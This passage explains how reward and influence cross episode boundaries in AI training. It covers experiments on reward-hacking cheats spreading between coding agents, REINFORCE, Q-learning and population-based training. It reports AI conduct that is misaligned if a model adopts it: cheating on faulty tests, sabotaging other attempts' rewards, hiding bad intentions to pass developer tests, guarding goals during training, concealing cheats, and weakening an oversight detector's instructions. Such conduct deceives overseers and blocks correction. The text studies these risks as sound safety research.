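Statisticians face a similar problem, called *interference*, when one person's treatment affects another person. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) distinguishes direct interference, in which one person's treatment affects another's outcome, from contagion, in which one person's outcome affects another's. According to *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025), data from a single point in time can't identify contagion as a causal process. If two agents submit the same trick, one could have copied the other, or both could have found it because they run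 the same model.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, run to separate these possibilities, with 20,111 agents and six frontier models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions told it not to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to report the problem if it couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

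The models' weights stayed fixed, so influence could not pass through them. In the team experiments, it could pass through a shared record of the code teammates had submitted in the previous round. Most versions labelled each entry "accepted" or "rejected".

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 33% in the first round of the team experiment. But the record was still empty in that round, so the agents couldn't have influenced one another. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. The sentence was a common cause, like the shared policy in the coin-toss example.

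Once the record contained teammates' work, 94% of agents who saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Some of this difference could come from the problem, since one that tempts an agent may tempt its teammates too. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the record, which is an intervention. The table shows the share of agents who cheated, with 78 agents behind each figure:

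| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect depends on the model as well as the path. In a similar experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. For gpt-5.6-luna, rejecting the cheat reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated.

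Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see six neighbours' code from the previous round. Each network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents, and the record had no labels. On the first problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings, the share ended at 12%. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

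Those last two figures don't measure the effect of a cheating neighbour by themselves, because Vaid didn't assign every agent's neighbours to cheat or not. Honest neighbours could also have an influence. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none who saw an empty record. The choice of problem also mattered a great deal. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. The planted records provide stronger evidence that cheating spreads from agent to agent.

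Another pair of experiments tested how the influence carries into a new task. Agents solved one problem with either a record of an accepted cheat or an empty record in view, then a second problem with an empty record. When both problems were in one conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen the cheat cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39% if the first agent had seen the cheat and 32% if it had not. The conversation was therefore the carry-over state for most of the influence.

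None of this requires an incentive to spread the cheat. The automatic check evaluated each agent's code separately, so a cheater's submission didn't become more likely to pass when a teammate copied it. The influence on other episodes was a side effect, as it is when an agent defects in the carry-over game.

Vaid knew where the paths were because the experiments created them. Outside such experiments, a graph based on the intended design can omit some of them. For example, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another.

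## Which boundary a learning algorithm respects

A causal graph can show that an action affects a later episode's reward. Whether training reinforces the action because of that effect depends on how the learning algorithm turns rewards into updates. Two algorithms with the same per-episode objective can therefore differ in whether they reinforce actions for their effects across an episode boundary.

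### Intuitive and incentivized episodes

In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, Joe Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes what designers call an episode from the period over which training puts pressure on a model. An *intuitive episode* is a natural-seeming unit of time that ends with a reward, such as a game of chess or a chatbot's conversation with one user. The *incentivized episode* begins at a given action and lasts as long as training updates respond to that action's consequences. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, no update can respond to what an action causes in August, so the incentivized episode lasts at most six months and may be much shorter.

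The two often coincide, because designers tend to choose units after which the environment resets. Carlsmith warns against assuming this and gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma between days. Each day, an agent can either take 1 unit of reward for itself or give 10 units to the next day's agent. The designer calls each day an episode. An agent that always gives receives 10 units a day from the second day on, while one that always takes receives 1 unit a day. If training puts pressure on the agent to give, the incentivized episode is longer than a day.

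After discussions with several researchers, Carlsmith concludes that some training algorithms don't favour giving, even though agents that give end up with more reward, and that this may well be the default. These algorithms reinforce the better action within the day and don't credit whatever led to a good start.

But he remains unsure about one case. Suppose the agent can't tell whether it received a gift from the day before, and the algorithm reinforces actions in proportion to how far the reward exceeds expectations. A day that starts with a gift goes much better than expected. Agents that give have more of these days, so perhaps the gifts reinforce giving after all.

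### Lucky starts under REINFORCE

We can check this for REINFORCE, one of the simplest *policy gradient* methods. Let p be the probability of giving, and let a parameter θ control p through the S-shaped logistic function. After each day, the algorithm changes θ by

learning rate × (reward − baseline) × score

The baseline is the reward that the algorithm expected. The *score* is the rate at which the logarithm of the chosen action's probability changes with θ. It is 1 − p if the agent gave and −p if it took. The average score is always zero:

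p·(1 − p) + (1 − p)·(−p) = 0

When the agent acts, the previous day's choice and the rewards that determined p and the baseline are already fixed. Given this history, a gift from the day before adds the same 10 units whatever the agent does now, and the algorithm multiplies them by a score that averages zero. Only the effect of today's action on today's reward remains in the expected update, and it favours taking.

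In Carlsmith's example, half of the days start with a gift. If the agent also gives half the time, the expected reward is 5.5, and the updates (before multiplying by the learning rate) are:

| Day before | Today | Reward | Reward − baseline | Change in θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave | Give | 10 | +4.5 | +2.25 |
| Gave | Take | 11 | +5.5 | −2.75 |
| Took | Give | 0 | −5.5 | −2.75 |
| Took | Take | 1 | −4.5 | +2.25 |

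A lucky start reinforces giving if the agent happens to give, but it reinforces taking even more if the agent happens to take. The average change is −0.25 whether or not the start is lucky, so lucky starts add noise but no bias.

The effect of the gift also cancels for an agent that gives 90% of the time. It has many lucky starts and gives on most of them, but the score is only 0.1 when it gives and −0.9 when it takes.

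In a single run, however, noise can push an agent close to always giving, and the agent may then take a long time to drift back. The average change in θ is −p(1 − p), which is about 25 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. On average, REINFORCE with a per-episode return follows only the part of the gradient computed with start states held fixed.

### When the baseline includes the next episode

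The cancellation requires a baseline that the present action can't affect. Some algorithms use the average reward of a batch of episodes as the baseline and subtract it from each episode's reward. If the batch contains consecutive episodes of an environment that never resets, this average includes the next episode's reward, which depends on the present action.

Neither Carlsmith nor Krueger and colleagues calculate the effect, but it is easy to work out for the carry-over game. Take a batch of N consecutive episodes with a fixed policy. Cooperating instead of defecting lowers the present reward by 1/2 and raises the next by 1, so the batch average rises by 1/(2N). The present reward minus the batch average therefore changes by

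−1/2 − 1/(2N)

This is −0.55 in a batch of 10 and −0.505 in a batch of 100, compared with −0.5 for a baseline from earlier episodes. The batch average discourages cooperation more because cooperating improves the next episode, which raises the average that the present episode is compared with. This doesn't apply to the last episode in the batch, because its successor isn't part of the average.

Averages of this kind are common in training language models. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, analyse methods that generate a group of answers to the same prompt and subtract the group's mean reward from each answer's reward. The results, called *advantages*, sum to zero within each group. This is harmless if the answers can't affect one another. But if eight attempts at a task share a file, an attempt that uses it to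 raise another's reward by 1 lowers its own advantage by 1/8, and one that lowers another's reward by 1 raises its own advantage by 1/8.

*Fitness-Seekers* (2026), a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, notes the same possibility for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), one of these methods. If one attempt sabotaged the rewards of the others in its group, training would select for the sabotage.

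An update rule can also favour behaviour that has nothing to do with the reward. Some group-based methods weight each answer in inverse proportion to its length. Short answers with above-average rewards then disproportionately influence the opening words they share with longer answers. Fontana and colleagues explain that this pushes the model toward shorter answers even when length is unrelated to quality.

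### Testing algorithms on two small problems

The carry-over game is one of two tests that Krueger and colleagues ran. An algorithm fails it by cooperating more often than it defects.

The other is a prediction problem. At each step, the learner predicts two random numbers, both with a mean of zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step. This adds just over 0.25 to the expected squared error on the second number and removes the next step's error on the first. A learner fails to the extent that it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number.

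Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed. The learner used gradient descent in the prediction problem and REINFORCE with a discount factor of 0 in the carry-over game. By the calculation above, REINFORCE with that discount factor should learn to defect.

The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added an outer loop. *Population-based training* (PBT) runs many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. After a fixed number of steps, called the *interval*, it replaces the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20%, learned parameters included, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Krueger and colleagues used populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners and ranked them by performance in the last step of each interval.

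Large populations often failed both tests, although the inner algorithm and the rewards were unchanged. Failures were more common with larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and with shorter intervals, which give the outer loop more chances to copy such a learner.

The ranking counts only one step's reward, but it compares whole policies, each of which has helped determine its own start state. After several steps, a learner that always cooperates ranks above one that always defects, so the outer loop favours the cooperator.

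Cooperation also occurred with an interval of a single step, where the outer loop has no longer horizon than the inner algorithm. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop exploits a correlation, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous step too. They give an example with five learners that all cooperate until one of them switches to defecting. The table continues the example until everyone cooperates again, assuming that the learners change only when the outer loop copies one over another:

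| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3–5 | Copying after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects: 1/2 | Cooperates: 0 | Cooperate: 0 | 1 replaces 2 |
| 2 | Defects: −1/2 | Defects: 1/2 | Cooperate: 0 | 2 replaces 1 (no change) |
| 3 | Defects: −1/2 | Defects: −1/2 | Cooperate: 0 | 3 replaces 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates: −1 | Defects: −1/2 | Cooperate: 0 | 3 replaces 1 (no change) |
| 5 | Cooperates: 0 | Defects: −1/2 | Cooperate: 0 | 3 replaces 2 |
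| 6 | Cooperates: 0 | Cooperates: −1 | Cooperate: 0 | 3 replaces 2 (no change) |

Defection spreads to one other learner because it gives a higher reward in the first step. Both defectors then receive lower rewards because of their earlier choices, and the outer loop replaces them with cooperators.

To test whether a longer horizon is enough by itself, Krueger and colleagues replaced PBT with a second REINFORCE algorithm that maximizes the total reward over the interval. The agent then cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step. This fits the earlier calculation for blocks of repeated choices, where cooperating increases total reward only in longer blocks.

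They also tried *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through different copies of the environment so that each learner rarely benefits from its own earlier choices. This greatly reduced failures on both tests but did not help in a simulated news recommender.

### How Q-learning can learn to cooperate

Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 can fail the carry-over test without any outer loop. In Krueger and colleagues' version, the agent estimates the value of each of the two actions by averaging all the rewards it has received for that action. It chooses the action with the higher estimate 90% of the time and picks at random the other 10%. Half of the random picks also land on the action with the higher estimate, so the agent takes the other action in 5% of steps.

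The estimates depend on how the agent usually behaves, because its last choice determines the present state:

| Usual choice | Average reward for defecting | Average reward for cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.45 | −0.95 |
| Cooperate | 0.45 | −0.05 |

Defecting is better by 1/2 in both rows. But if the agent changes its usual choice during the run, its estimates mix rewards from both rows. Most of its cooperation may have come after cooperation, and many of its defections after defection. The two actions can then look about equally good, and the agent can enter a cycle:

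1. While it mostly cooperates, it occasionally defects at random. These defections usually earn 1/2, so the estimate for defecting rises, but slowly because the agent seldom updates it.
2. Once defecting looks better, the agent switches to it.
3. Each further defection follows another defection and earns −1/2. The agent now updates this estimate at almost every step, so it falls quickly.
4. Cooperating looks better again, and the agent switches back. Its first cooperation earns −1, but the estimate for cooperating averages so many rewards that it hardly changes.

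By a rough calculation, the agent cooperates about 90% of the time in this cycle. It cooperates about 19 times for every random defection. One of those cooperations usually follows a defection and earns −1, so the estimate for cooperating is about −0.05. The estimate for defecting stays near that level only if about 45% of defections follow a cooperation, which means about 2.2 defections in total for every random one. The agent therefore cooperates in roughly 19 out of 21 steps.

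This is close to what Krueger and colleagues observed. In three of the five runs they show in the main text, the agent cooperated about 80–90% of the time. Across all 30 runs, 10 agents mostly cooperated, with estimates of around −0.07 for both actions. The others learned to defect, with estimates of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating, as in the first row of the table. These runs lasted 3,000 steps. Cooperation also persisted in runs of 50,000 steps, but they did not prove that it lasts forever.

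To get this result, Krueger and colleagues gave each agent an artificial memory of earning −1/2 for defecting and started it in the state "cooperated last time". Without this initialization, every agent learned to defect. The experiment therefore shows that Q-learning can cross an objective boundary, but it provides little evidence about how often this would happen in practice.

*Non-myopia stories* is an online post about how models trained on short-term rewards could come to pursue longer-term ones. In the discussion of the post, one contributor wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had shown this without meta-learning, in which an outer loop trains learners. Another pointed to Krueger and colleagues' Q-learner.

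The agent's estimates mix the effect of an action with the effect of the state in which the agent tends to take it. An agent that cooperates is often in a good state, but only because it cooperated last time. If it could see its last choice, it could keep separate estimates for the two states, and defecting would have the higher estimate in both. REINFORCE avoids the problem even when the agent can't see its last choice, because the score cancels the effect of the start state.

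### The news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, the simulation draws a user. A small neural network predicts which type of article the user will click and puts that type at the top. The user then clicks an article according to their interests.

The recommendation always makes users of that type more interested in the kind of article at the top. It also makes them more or less likely to return, depending on how much that kind of article interests them.

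Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, both with and without PBT. Every 10 steps, the outer loop copied the most accurate learners without adjusting their settings. With PBT, accuracy improved faster, but the user base and users' interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. Typically, almost all users belonged to a single type after a few hundred steps.

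Krueger and colleagues also compared learners at the same level of accuracy, because more accurate recommenders might change users more for reasons unrelated to the outer loop. PBT caused more shift than ordinary training above 60% accuracy and less below it. They suggest that only fairly strong learners can exploit the opportunity the outer loop creates.

The simulation assumes that recommendations change users, so it can't show how much real recommenders change them. The results also depended on the simulation's settings, but were similar as long as the user types started out about equally common and the user base changed faster than users' interests.

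### Selection by developers and through memory

An outer loop can be outside the training algorithm. Carlsmith mentions researchers who try several learning algorithms and keep whichever works best. He also gives a simplified example of selection within training, in which 1,000 agents play 100 games of StarCraft each, learning as they go, and a designer keeps the one that does best in the final game. This selection favours sacrificing reward in earlier games if that helps an agent do better in the last.

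Carlsmith expects such outer loops to exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent in many cases. In the StarCraft example, choosing one agent out of 1,000 provides about as much information as ten yes-or-no answers, while the inner algorithm can update every agent after every game.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes training as selecting among *cognitive patterns*, computations in a model that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence to the extent that the actions it produces cause it to. The post represents this with a causal graph from actions to influence after training. The basic version assumes an idealized policy gradient method, so the only route is through reward in the current training episode. *Physics of RL* (2026) is a toy model that formalizes some of the same dynamics.

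According to the post, developers' choices can also favour models that give up present reward for later influence, even if every training update respects the episode boundary. Developers test models before release and change the training if they dislike the results. For example, they could credibly offer a model a high reward for harmful behaviour. A model that cares only about reward in the current episode would accept, and the developers might then train the behaviour away. A model that aims to stay in use would refuse. The developers want to select models with good intentions, but a model that hides bad ones could also pass.

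A memory that many copies of a model can read and write to creates another route between episodes. A note that leads agents to write similar notes can spread from one episode to the next while the model's parameters stay the same. Vaid's experiments showed a related effect, in which cheating spread between agents through a record of earlier work.

The behavioral selection model is less useful when each update depends heavily on what the AI has already learned. The post acknowledges that selection on behaviour is then a poor guide to what the AI learns. For instance, an AI that gets caught using a trick early in training may never try it again, even if a subtler version would earn more reward.

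### An objection to the incentivized episode

Carlsmith defines the incentivized episode as a period beyond which training doesn't directly pressure the model to care about consequences. A commenter on his text argues that this definition establishes only what does the incentivizing, and that what the model is incentivized to care about is a separate question. The commenter therefore considers "incentivizing episode" a better name.

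Suppose developers could read a model's internal activity and rewarded signs that it cared about the distant future. Each update would depend only on what was happening in the present, but the training would directly encourage long-term goals. The comment also compares this to keeping x² small by keeping x small. How well this works depends on how reliably the two go together, not on whether we manipulate x² directly.

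*Non-myopia stories* describes another way this could happen. An AI rewarded at the end of each day for the stamps it has collected could develop long-term goals by simulating a person who has such goals.

Carlsmith accepts part of this point. His example is a model that earns reward for collecting gold coins within ten minutes. A model with the goal "collect as many coins as possible over all time" might earn more reward than one with a ten-minute goal, perhaps because the longer-term goal is simpler and leaves more capacity for finding coins. He agrees that it would be natural to say that training directly pressures the model towards the longer-term goal. He still calls that goal "beyond-episode", because what happens after ten minutes does not affect the updates.

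The objection is therefore correct about goals, but it doesn't undermine a definition based only on consequences. In the dilemma between days, we can still ask whether tomorrow's 10 units reinforce today's gift. Even if they don't, training could make an agent care about tomorrow in another way, such as by rewarding it for saying that it does.

An overseer might predict how many coins an action will yield next week and reward the model for them today. If the predictions were perfect, the updates could be the same as if the overseer had waited for the coins. Carlsmith still excludes next week's coins from the incentivized episode, because he counts only consequences that occur before the update and influence it. Under his definition, MONA's approval can therefore encourage useful preparation for later steps without extending the incentivized episode, as long as the overseer doesn't wait to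 see the results.

Causal sensitivity also needs a narrower definition than the literal one. Under REINFORCE, a gift changes tomorrow's reward, which changes tomorrow's update. The updates are then literally sensitive to a consequence beyond today, although they don't favour giving on average. A stricter test would be whether the later reward shifts the average update in favour of the action that caused it. It doesn't across the daily boundary under REINFORCE with a baseline from earlier rewards, but it does in the outer loops that taught agents to cooperate.

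### Episodes in language-model training

The incentivized episode can also be longer than the designer's unit when a model learns to predict text. Language models typically train by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Carlsmith points out that this training rewards computations that help with later tokens as well as the next one, so it would be a mistake to treat each prediction as a separate episode. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, later positions in the text can use the computations from earlier ones. When the model makes an error at a later token, the update also adjusts the earlier computations that contributed to the error.

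The model's predictions don't change the training text, so the influence passes through the model's internal computations, whereas in the carry-over game it passes through the environment.

Redwood Research defines a reinforcement learning episode as the set of actions that share reward with the current action. An episode in this sense need not match a transcript. If developers reward a model for completing a task, then reward it separately for honestly reporting whether it cheated, the task and the report are different episodes. Work from many transcripts can also belong to one episode if it all contributes to a single reward.

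This definition identifies the intended boundary of the objective, but influence can still cross it if one episode's actions affect the baseline for another. Incentives can also differ between actions within an episode. Language models commonly receive a single reward at the end, so without discounting, every action has the same return. But algorithms often limit how much an update can change each action's probability, and once an action reaches that limit, a higher return no longer increases its reinforcement.

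*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* (2026) considers a hypothetical model that pursues reward for its own sake. Such a model might pursue reward only in the current episode, or also reward for other copies of itself. If training episodes are completely isolated, neither kind of model can affect other episodes, so training may not distinguish between the two kinds. According to the post, current training seems to exert little or no pressure against the broader goal.

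Krueger and colleagues describe a variant of the carry-over game in which cooperation doesn't reduce the immediate reward but still improves the next episode. The average update is then zero for REINFORCE with a baseline from earlier rewards. The later benefit doesn't reinforce cooperation, but an agent that starts out cooperative is under no systematic pressure to stop.

If episodes interact but have separate rewards, training can pressure the model to respect the boundary. For example, a model that cheated on a task might conceal this in its report so that developers don't fix the loophole and later copies can use it too, but concealing it would lower the model's reward for the report. Similarly, if several copies work on the same code and each earns reward for its own part, a copy that spends time helping the others may do worse on its own part.

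Such training wouldn't necessarily remove the broader goal. A sufficiently capable model might pursue only the current episode's reward during training so that the updates don't change its goals. The post calls this *goal-guarding*. If a near-future model pursues reward for its own sake, the post tentatively gives a 55% chance that it will care only about the current episode, 25% that it will have a broader goal and guard it, and 20% that it will have a broader goal but not guard it.

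Direct evidence for these estimates is limited. The post cites a model that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit faulty rewards. When they asked it to write instructions for a system that would detect such behaviour, it tried to weaken the instructions, although the system wouldn't apply to its current episode. This suggests that a model can act to protect similar behaviour in other episodes, but it isn't evidence that ordinary training would produce such a model. Redwood Research's follow-up post, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), warns that it speculates about the future and that much of its analysis might be wrong.
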